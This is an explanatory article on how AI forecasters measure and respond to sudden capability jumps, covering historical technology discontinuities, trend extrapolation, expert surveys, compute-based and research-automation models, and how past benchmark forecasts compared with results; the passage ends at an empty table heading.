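# How AI Forecasters Respond to Sudden Capability Jumps

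## What counts as a jump in AI capability

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when. Research groups, AI companies, prediction platforms and expert panels make these estimates, and governments, investors and safety teams use them to plan. Many forecasters start by extending a past trend, because AI has improved quickly and fairly regularly on several measures. Occasionally, a new system is far better than the trend implied. The size of that surprise, and whether it should change expectations of the next system, depend on what people measured and what they expected beforehand.

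### Forecasts and measurements

A probability forecast assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A forecaster asked when an AI system will first do a particular job might give a median of 2032 and an 80% interval from 2028 to 2045. She thinks the event is as likely to happen before 2032 as after it, with a 10% chance that it happens before 2028 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2045 or never. Forecasters can get these numbers by trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past results and extending it. They can also use elicitation, which means asking people for a probability or a date, alone or in a panel, survey or tournament. Some panels recruit superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

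A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the things they call 20% likely should occur. A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. An 80% interval should miss one time in five, so a single surprise is little evidence about a forecaster. A run of surprises in the same direction is stronger evidence, though weaker than it seems if one unusually fast year caused them all.

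Forecasters often predict benchmark results. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred mathematics problems with known answers, and the score is usually the percentage a system gets right. These percentages are a poor measure of trends in ability. If all the problems are hard, scores stay near zero for years while systems improve, climb steeply once systems can solve problems of that difficulty, and flatten near 100%. The scores therefore show a jump even if the underlying ability grew steadily.

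METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, avoids part of this problem by measuring a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating task length to each system's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself runs. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and is shorter.

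Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch uses a statistical model to assign each AI system one ability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, choosing the values that best fit all the results together. This lets Epoch compare two systems that never took the same test. But a large gain in one field, such as mathematics, may barely change the index.

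### The size of a jump

A capability jump is an advance well ahead of what the earlier trend predicted for that date. Its size is a length of time, namely the amount of usual progress that arrived at once:

size of jump = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years since the previous value

The method comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of the history of technology by AI Impacts, a research group interested in the future of AI. The group kept adding to the study until 2020. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the usual rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

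When a quantity grows by a constant percentage, a jump can be measured in time by counting doublings. Suppose a time horizon has been doubling every six months, and a new system arrives six months after the last one with a horizon eight times as long. That is three doublings, which would usually take eighteen months. Only six months passed, so the jump is one year.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* notes that, because of the subtraction at the end, the jump is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of progress comes at once. This late catch-up would still shock people who had stopped expecting progress.

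### Why progress can look sudden

A level shift is a one-off step up, after which progress continues at the old rate. If the best score on a test has been rising by ten points a year, and one release adds thirty before the yearly gain returns to ten, a forecaster should shift the trend line up without changing its slope. The steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was an extreme one-off jump. Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history*, her summary of the AI Impacts findings, that on many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

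In a change of pace, the rate of progress rises and stays higher, whether or not there is a step at the start. A forecaster who mistakes this for a level shift will make larger errors each year. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, had both a step and a faster rate afterward. In 1987 researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin, which AI Impacts estimates was 140 years ahead of trend. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and it went on to rise by 5.7 kelvin a year. The printing press is closer to a pure change of pace. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43, while the step when the press arrived hardly stood out from those of nearby centuries.

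Threshold effects arise when steady improvement suddenly makes a task possible. Suppose a job has twenty steps and any error ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job about 12% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82% of the time. Intercontinental missiles are a historical example. A missile that coasts for most of its flight must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one able to do it was bound to be far faster than any aircraft. Grace argues that someone following the rise in rocket speeds could have predicted this, which makes threshold effects the easiest sudden changes to forecast, provided that people track the right underlying quantity.

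The last kind of jump is disclosure, in which a capability that already existed inside a company becomes public. Suppose a developer usually keeps each new model internal for six months, but releases its latest one immediately. Outsiders' charts would show six months of progress in a day, though the company's own engineers would have seen nothing unusual. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the developers that use models internally before releasing them.

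On the day of the surprise, these explanations can be very hard to tell apart. AI Impacts' researchers had a working rule for their own trend lines. They kept the old rate after one jump and started a new, faster trend only after a second jump in a row. Grace's results suggest that this may be too slow. Fifteen of the trends in the study had a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of the link may also be automatic, since the early points on a much steeper line tend to lie far above the old one.

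### Large breaks in the history of technology

AI Impacts studied how common big jumps are in technology generally, as a starting point for expectations about AI. Its researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, using questions on Facebook and Quora, a cash bounty, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They kept the cases for which they could find data and ended with 38 trends. They called a jump substantial if it equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and large if it equaled more than a hundred. They called it robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly fell outside it.

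The study found 88 substantial jumps in 20 of the trends, and 39 of those jumps were large. Most came from data series so short or noisy that a departure from the best-fitting line was not very surprising. Ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
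| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
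| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | temperature | 140 |

The 1919 transatlantic flight is an example of this calculation. In the crossing records that AI Impacts compiled, the fastest liner averaged about 11 knots in 1841 and about 26 in 1909, a gain of 0.22 knots a year. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber across at 106 knots. At the liners' rate, the extra 80 knots would have taken about 361 years. Only about ten had passed since the last record, so the flight was about 351 years ahead of the trend. Aeroplane speed had not jumped in the same way. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could already fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record liner of 1909, so with enough range it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Planes got faster over the next sixteen years,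 but none could cover the distance until 1919, so all of that gain appeared in the record at once.

Other entries in the table depend heavily on the analyst's choices. The 400-year figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes that ship size grew exponentially. The warship data that AI Impacts used as a stand-in fit a hyperbola better, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line, and measured against that curve the jump is only 11 or 13 years. Whether nuclear weapons count as a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts an early atomic bomb at about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development costs, and TNT at roughly $10,500 per ton in 1920, both in 2014 dollars. The figures are rough and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but they give no evidence of a jump in explosive power per dollar.

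About 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers had looked for abrupt cases, so this is a loose upper bound for technology in general. The average chance of such a jump in any one year was about 0.1% per trend. Though rare, these jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in the data. Trends in product features, such as a ship's size or a building's height, averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. Grace guesses, but is not sure, that narrow measures are more prone to jumps than the broad ones that average over them. If she is right, a single AI benchmark should jump more often than a composite such as the ECI.

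Two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, concerned AI, and neither had a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a 2007 step in chess ratings as worth a little over five years of earlier progress, which is too small to count under the study's definition. The ten-year cut-off suits pyramids and bridges, but it makes the AI result less reassuring, because a five-year jump would be an enormous surprise to anyone who plans around AI.

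### Small steps and their predictability

Progress may also come in jumps on a much finer scale. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) examined 1.74 million records of electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. Punctuated equilibrium is a term from evolutionary biology for long stability broken by short bursts of change. For each capability, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they tracked the best products available each year and counted an advance whenever that frontier improved by more than about 26%. They found 63 episodes of advance across 29 capabilities, and 49 of them (77.8%) lasted a single observed year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, that first gain accounted for an average of 79.3% of the total improvement.

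This is compatible with breaks being rare in the AI Impacts data, because a 26% improvement is a far lower threshold than a century of progress. A frontier can move in steps and still stay close to its long-run trend. Some of the steps also come from the method. M'Hamdi and Jeong define the frontier as the best level so far, so it necessarily stays flat between records, and they have not yet compared their results with what the same method would show if progress were smooth.

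They also tried to predict the advances, which bears more directly on forecasting. For 204 capabilities, they trained one model on the frontier's own history and another on that history plus twenty market indicators, such as competition among manufacturers, then tested both on later years. Adding the indicators made the forecasts worse in fifteen of the nineteen test years. When the model with the indicators forecast a 20% to 30% chance of an advance, its average forecast was 24.0%, but advances followed 10.7% of the time. The simpler model's Brier score was 0.098, about what a forecaster would have scored by answering 11%, the overall frequency of advances, every time. Electronic components differ greatly from AI systems, and the indicators left out prices and sales. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that more data about an industry will reveal when its next advance is due.

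### The case for continuity and the case for breaks

Long before there was much data on AI, people disagreed about whether its progress would be continuous. Much of the argument was about progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Forecasters who expect continuity note that large breaks are rare in other fields and ask why AI would be an exception. They expect continuity mainly because an important new product usually replaces one that was only slightly worse. For example, software can spread to millions of machines overnight, but on each of them it mostly replaces an earlier version. They add that when many well-funded teams work on the same problems, ideas that have huge effects and cost little to develop become scarce.

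Those who disagree argue that intelligence may be unlike ships and explosives. Humans are close to other apes in evolutionary time but vastly more successful, so a modest change in brains may have brought a disproportionate gain in ability. Intelligence might also rest on a few simple insights, in which case finding the last one could bring as much progress as decades of ordinary work. And AI that improves AI research could help produce better AI, which could then improve the research further. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has compared this process to a nuclear chain reaction. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, explains that the comparison is with a pile of fissile material that turns quickly from inert to highly reactive, not with the leap in explosive power between TNT and the bomb.

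AI Impacts found none of these arguments convincing and called the question open. Its researchers answered that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now excel at, that society has discovered many simple things without large breaks, and that feedback loops are common but rarely dominate. The reply on feedback is the most vulnerable to new evidence because it holds only while AI contributes little to AI research. AI Impacts had also called the base rate extremely low when it had confirmed only around five jumps of more than ten years. After the full study, Grace concluded that breaks were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

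Another approach is to ask what kind of technology AI resembles. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considers the possibility that AI will be like large ships and buildings, which are mostly scaled-up versions of existing things, rather than like lasers or nuclear weapons. This comparison supports the case for continuous progress less than one might expect, because a pyramid, a ship and a bridge are among the ten largest clear breaks.

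AI Impacts said it would change its mind if it saw at least one substantial jump in recent AI progress, on a measure that people had already been working to improve. Continuous progress can also surprise people, because it can be very fast. CeSIA, a French AI-safety centre, cites the researcher Paul Christiano's picture of a "slow" transition to advanced AI as something like the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster. At that speed, a forecaster who checked the results once a year would see what looked like a jump each time, even though progress was continuous.

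## How forecasts of AI capability are made

Forecasters of AI capability extend past trends, ask people what they expect, estimate how much computing power a capability will need, or model AI research itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for RAND, a policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Expected dates for AGI had moved earlier under every method. But hardly anyone outside the original teams had tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models, and no forecaster had a track record on AGI because it had not yet arrived.

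### Extending a trend

Forecasters who extrapolate trends must first choose an indicator, and many benchmarks are unsuitable because a percentage score cannot pass 100. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was meant to stay difficult for years. GPT-3 scored about 44% on it in 2020, and by 2024 several models had passed 86%, close to the roughly 90% that human experts score. Forecasters therefore prefer measures with no upper limit, such as METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) or the amount of computation used in training.

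The next step is to fit a curve. If a quantity grows by a constant percentage, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time. For a quantity that doubles every *d* days:

value after *t* days = starting value × 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

The same formula, turned round, gives the date at which the quantity reaches some target:

days until the target = *d* × log₂(target ÷ starting value)

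METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. A forty-hour working week is about eight times as long, or three doublings. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach forty hours after 21 months, in August 2027. If it doubled every four months instead, it would reach forty hours in November 2026. The date a forecaster arrives at depends partly on which years of data they choose to fit.

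Forecasters can apply the formula to any growing quantity, whether or not its growth can continue. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the path to very capable AI, applied it to the revenue of the leading AI companies. That revenue was about $20 billion a year and was multiplying by about 4.1 annually. If that rate held, it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is something silly about the calculation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. It still gives the result some weight because AI could in principle do any kind of work.

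An indicator can also become a poor measure of the ability it is supposed to track. When researchers hid an answer option in MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions in training. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark that uses automated tests to check solutions to real software problems. A study in METR's *Notes* found that roughly half of the AI solutions that passed were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept. Funding is another concern. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

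A jump breaks the assumption that *d* is constant. Sarma and colleagues conclude that trend extrapolation cannot predict discontinuities, whether breakthroughs or plateaus. Error bands around the fitted line help only a little, because they are based on how far past results fell from the line and so cover only deviations of similar size.

### Asking people

Elicited forecasts can take account of things that charts don't show, such as a researcher's sense that a method is nearing its limits. But the answers depend on the question. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would outperform humans at every task, and the median answer for a 50% chance was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2023 median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues present this 69-year gap as an effect of framing. However, they also treat labour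 automation as a harder milestone because it requires companies to deploy the technology, and if it is harder, framing cannot explain the whole gap.

The survey asked about the same milestones in two formats, requesting either the probability of an event by a given year or the year in which its probability would reach a given level. Someone with consistent beliefs would give matching answers in both formats, but the results were very different. Framing can shift the median by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same, about as much as the whole change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A trend in survey results is therefore informative only if the wording has not changed.

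Different people may answer each round of a forecasting survey. A longitudinal panel avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly, so a change in the median forecast reflects changed opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and published the panel's first results in November 2025.

Organisers then combine the answers, usually by taking the median. Suppose five forecasters give a breakthrough probabilities of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 80%. The median is 10% and the mean is 22%. Using the median keeps one extreme answer from distorting the result, but readers who see only the median can't tell that a minority strongly expects a jump. Real panels can be almost this divided. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked how likely it was that, by 2040, AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem,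 one of seven famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, people can revise their probabilities at any time, and the site combines everyone's forecasts into a community prediction. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event occurs, so a price of 30 cents for a share that pays $1 implies a probability of about 30%. Both kinds of forecast change within days of a new model's release, whereas an annual survey can be a year out of date. Speed is useful after a real jump in capability, but it also allows brief excitement to affect the forecasts.

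The Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. It differs from the expert survey partly because a platform must define exactly what will count as AGI in order to settle the question, and a list of specific tests is easier to satisfy than the broad idea behind it. Long-range markets also tie up traders' money until the question closes and have few traders, and someone with a stake in an AI company may gain more from moving the price than from being right.

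Combining forecasts works best when people's errors cancel out, but a sudden jump tends to make many forecasters err in the same direction. If a hundred people all expect the recent pace to continue, their combined forecast may be little better than one person's. Many forecasters read the same charts and know one another, and Sarma and colleagues warn that these shared networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

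### Comparing the computing power available and required

Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made early compute-based forecasts by asking when computers would match the number of operations the brain performs each second. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked instead when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI published a step-by-step summary of the report in 2022.

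Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 had taken about 10^23 of them. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has several defensible answers, which she called anchors. She estimated a range for each and weighted them by plausibility.

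| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | a network as powerful as the brain, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
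| Neural network, long horizon | feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The horizon in this table is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped, and is unrelated to METR's time horizon. The effect of a change shows immediately when a model is predicting the next word, but might take months of results to show when it is learning to run a business. Cotra named this horizon as her largest source of uncertainty. She gave the other 10% of the weight to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low.

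She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a millionfold fall. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the biggest economy. Until these limits applied, the three trends together would multiply effective compute by about 2.5 each year.

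The forecast date for each possible requirement is the year when affordable effective compute reaches it. Averaging over the weighted requirements gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The calculated median was 2052, and Cotra rounded her own to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post-mortem on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why that date came to look about twenty years too late. It relies on John Crox's 2025 comparison of such models' assumptions with data that Epoch collected afterwards. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Her big error was on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the 30% she had assumed. Overall, effective compute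 grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year. At that rate, a gap of ten orders of magnitude takes just under ten years to close, compared with about 25 years at a factor of 2.5.

The 30% came mainly from a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. The amount halved every sixteen months, an improvement of about 68% a year. Cotra then lengthened the halving time, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on a broad ability they cannot yet measure. According to the post-mortem, the error came from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Lengthening the halving time made the error worse, but even the original figure would have been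 far too low. Cotra had told readers that she spent less time on this input than on any of the other main ones.

Cotra misjudged the speed of a steady trend, which is a separate problem from a sudden jump. A jump would break the model's assumption that inputs grow smoothly towards a fixed requirement. A new training method might suddenly make existing computers ten times as effective, or show that the requirement had been set far too high. Cotra did allow for "breakthrough" progress that would make an impossible training run feasible, but she based this on judgement because a smooth efficiency trend contains no such events. The model also forecasts only one milestone, so a surprisingly good system in 2026 changes the result only if the forecaster decides that it is evidence about algorithms or the anchors.

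### Modelling AI research

Cotra treated algorithmic progress as a trend set outside her model, while Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy made it depend partly on research done by AI. His best guess was that training an AI able to perform every task would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to perform 20% of them. In his simulations, the median time to cross that gap was only three years, because investment rises and AI systems do more of the research that improves their successors.

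The AI Futures Project's model, released in December 2025, follows this loop in more detail. Effective compute determines how much of the coding AI can do, and AI and human engineers together determine how quickly a company can build its experiments. The company also needs computing power to run them, so extra coding help becomes less useful once experiments have to wait for free machines. What the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and interpreting their results. These lessons make the software more efficient. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the loop starts again. Each improvement takes more effort than the last because researchers find the easier ideas first.

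Two milestones divide the simulation into stages. The Automated Coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than its entire staff of human software engineers. The Superhuman AI Researcher can fully take over AI research. After that, progress depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. If it does, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and in some runs AI goes from the Superhuman AI Researcher to far beyond the best people in every field within months. In other runs, the acceleration fades until more computing power arrives. The forecasters took some inputs from data and guessed the rest. When they rebuilt their earlier model, mostly by changing how it handled research automation, their median forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, a bigger shift than any new evidence had caused.

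The model still needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. At first the forecasters based this on METR's time horizon, choosing the task length that would correspond to an Automated Coder and extending the trend until it reached that length. The right length is unclear, as is whether any finite length would be enough. The shape of the trend matters even more. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. An infinite number of doublings then takes 6 ÷ 0.1 = 60 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after five years. With a constant six-month doubling time, it grows about a thousandfold in the same period. The existing data are not enough to determine which curve is right. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, found that changing the one parameter that controls the curve's shape could move the forecast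 arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to time horizons, and it now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the calculation assumes uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Raising uplift minus one from 1 to 19 then takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. A target of 32 instead of 20 adds only about four months, so the choice of target matters much less than it does with time horizons.

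The starting uplift matters more, and it is hard to measure. A METR study found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, but self-reports are somewhat suspect. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Kwa argued in July that the uplift was plausibly above 2, based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the Automated Coder is 33 months away if the starting uplift is 1.2 and 13 months away if it is 4.

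The other new anchor is revenue. The leading developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecasters guess how much such a company would earn when it first has an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe but only loosely tied to coding ability, because it also depends on profit margins and how much computing power the company reserves for customers.

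With Kokotajlo's estimates, all three anchors gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. That seems reasonable only up to a point, because he chose the numbers for all three. The project also acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

### A smaller model of the same loop

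Kwa thought the AI Futures Model, with its 33 parameters, was too hard to understand and too sensitive to the time horizon. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he reduced the loop to eight parameters and two equations:

rate of increase of *S* = (*L* ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

*f* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*E* ÷ (*C* × *S*))^*v*)

*S* is software efficiency, *C* is computing power, *L* is human labour and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half of those tasks.

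In the first equation, people work only on the tasks that AI cannot do. When AI does half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining task, and when it does 99%, a hundred times as many can. The exponent α accounts for diminishing returns to this extra labour. If α is 0.25, a hundred times the labour raises research output only about threefold. The exponent ζ accounts for diminishing returns to computing power in the same way. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, once software is a hundred times better, the same research effort improves it at a tenth of the original percentage rate.

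The second equation relates effective compute to the share of tasks automated. The relationship is an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it, and the parameter *v* sets how steep it is. Within Kwa's range for *v*, raising the automated share from 50% to 73% takes about 4 to 67 times as much effective compute.

He assumed that AI could already do 25% to 50% of research tasks in January 2026 and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. He also assumed that computing power would grow by a factor of 2.6 each year and the human workforce would double each year until 2029, when both would slow. In the median simulation, AI does 99% of AI research tasks in 2032. That date is most sensitive to β and *v*. The split between labour and computing power has little effect on it because both are growing fast.

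Several of Kwa's assumptions make the date later than it would be in the AI Futures Model. He does not treat research taste as a separate skill, he assumes that AI never takes over all the work, and he has capability growth speed up only if its inputs grow faster. His assumption that computing power can substitute for labour without limit makes the date earlier. After trying variations of his model, he concluded that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it.

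This is a strong conclusion to draw from about fifteen hours of work. By Kwa's account, his parameter values are educated guesses taken from other timeline models and from asking around, and his path for computing power after 2030 roughly copies that of the AI Futures Model. Because the two models share assumptions, their agreement suggests that the extra detail makes little difference, but not that those assumptions are correct. Kwa's model is also hard to check against the past, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

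In both models, the share of research that AI can do depends smoothly on effective compute, so the equations cannot generate a jump such as one release that automates half the remaining tasks. The forecaster would have to enter the jump as a new starting point and run the model again.

### Room for a break

A model can produce a wide range of dates without allowing for a break in the trend. Each run of Kwa's simulation draws values for *v*, β and the other parameters once and keeps them until the end. Some runs are fast and some are slow, but none switches from one trend to another partway through. The range of dates represents uncertainty about which smooth path AI progress is on.

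Curve-fitting allows for sudden jumps even less, since it produces a single path with a margin of error. A forecaster could simulate jumps by giving each year a small chance of one, but their size and frequency would have to come from other data, such as AI Impacts' count of jumps in other technologies. Cotra's allowance for breakthroughs was an addition of this kind.

The AI Futures Model can represent a change of pace, because the feedback from AI to AI research can speed up progress without any outside shock. It has no comparable mechanism for a level shift. How sharply progress accelerates in the model also depends on which factors it includes. Until 2026 it left out the time a company needs to retrain its systems on new algorithms, and adding this made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts.

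Forecasts based on judgement can account for any kind of break in a trend. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety research group Redwood Research wrote that ordinary progress looked too slow to automate all of AI research before 2028, and that most of the remaining ways this could happen involved a large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Sarma and colleagues suggest that scenario exercises, and even science fiction, may suit such qualitative breaks better than extrapolation does.

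When a forecaster publishes only a single number, readers can't tell what kind of progress she expects. A 10% chance of full automation by 2028 could mean that she expects steady progress and is slightly unsure of its speed, or that she sees a one-in-ten chance of a breakthrough and almost no chance of full automation without one. If progress in 2027 is ordinary, she has learned something about the trend in the first case, but in the second she may still be waiting for the breakthrough.

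## How past forecasts compared with results

Since 2019 several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and later compared them with what happened. The most striking misses were underestimates, above all in mathematics. But forecasters got some questions almost exactly right and greatly overestimated progress on others.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, and his group opened a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Between sixty and seventy people forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The group offered $5,000 in prizes per benchmark.

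One of the four was MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best system at the time scored 6.9%. The combined forecast for June 2022 was 12.7%, but Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%. The forecasters had expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so Minerva's score came almost three years earlier than they had forecast.

Google released the result on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had waited one more day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high, and the forecasters would have been badly wrong about 2023 instead.

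The forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, predicting 57.1% when the result was 67.5%. They came closer on a video-recognition benchmark, predicting 73.0% when the result was 75.3%. On the fourth benchmark, which measures how well image classifiers handle deliberately distorted pictures, they predicted 70.4% and the result was 66.6%. The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would have two or more results fall outside their 90% intervals about one time in twenty.

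The contest's weaknesses included a low average payout, around $20 per question, and Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have held up without that limit, but he did not think his MATH forecast would have. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which could enter any distribution. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

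Specialists would probably have done no better. The crowd's high forecasts surprised Steinhardt in 2021, and he wrote that 80% on MATH by 2028 "still just seems wild to me". When his group first released the benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond existing systems.

In July 2022, after Minerva's result, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. Accuracy on MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result was at his 66th. The Metaculus community's forecasts from the same day were similar, and he judged them slightly better than his own. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information and did well on MATH, but the MMLU result, set by GPT-4, was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had already said publicly that their median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was too low, because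 combining two existing systems should give about 74%.

Two benchmarks are too few to show who forecasts better. The scores also depended on the contest's rules. Another technique in the paper that set the MATH record would have raised the MATH score by about ten points, but it used training data the rules did not allow.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise between June and October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. It rewarded them for accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

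Four of those answers were AI results that far exceeded most people's expectations. The figures below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities each group had given to the outcome.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
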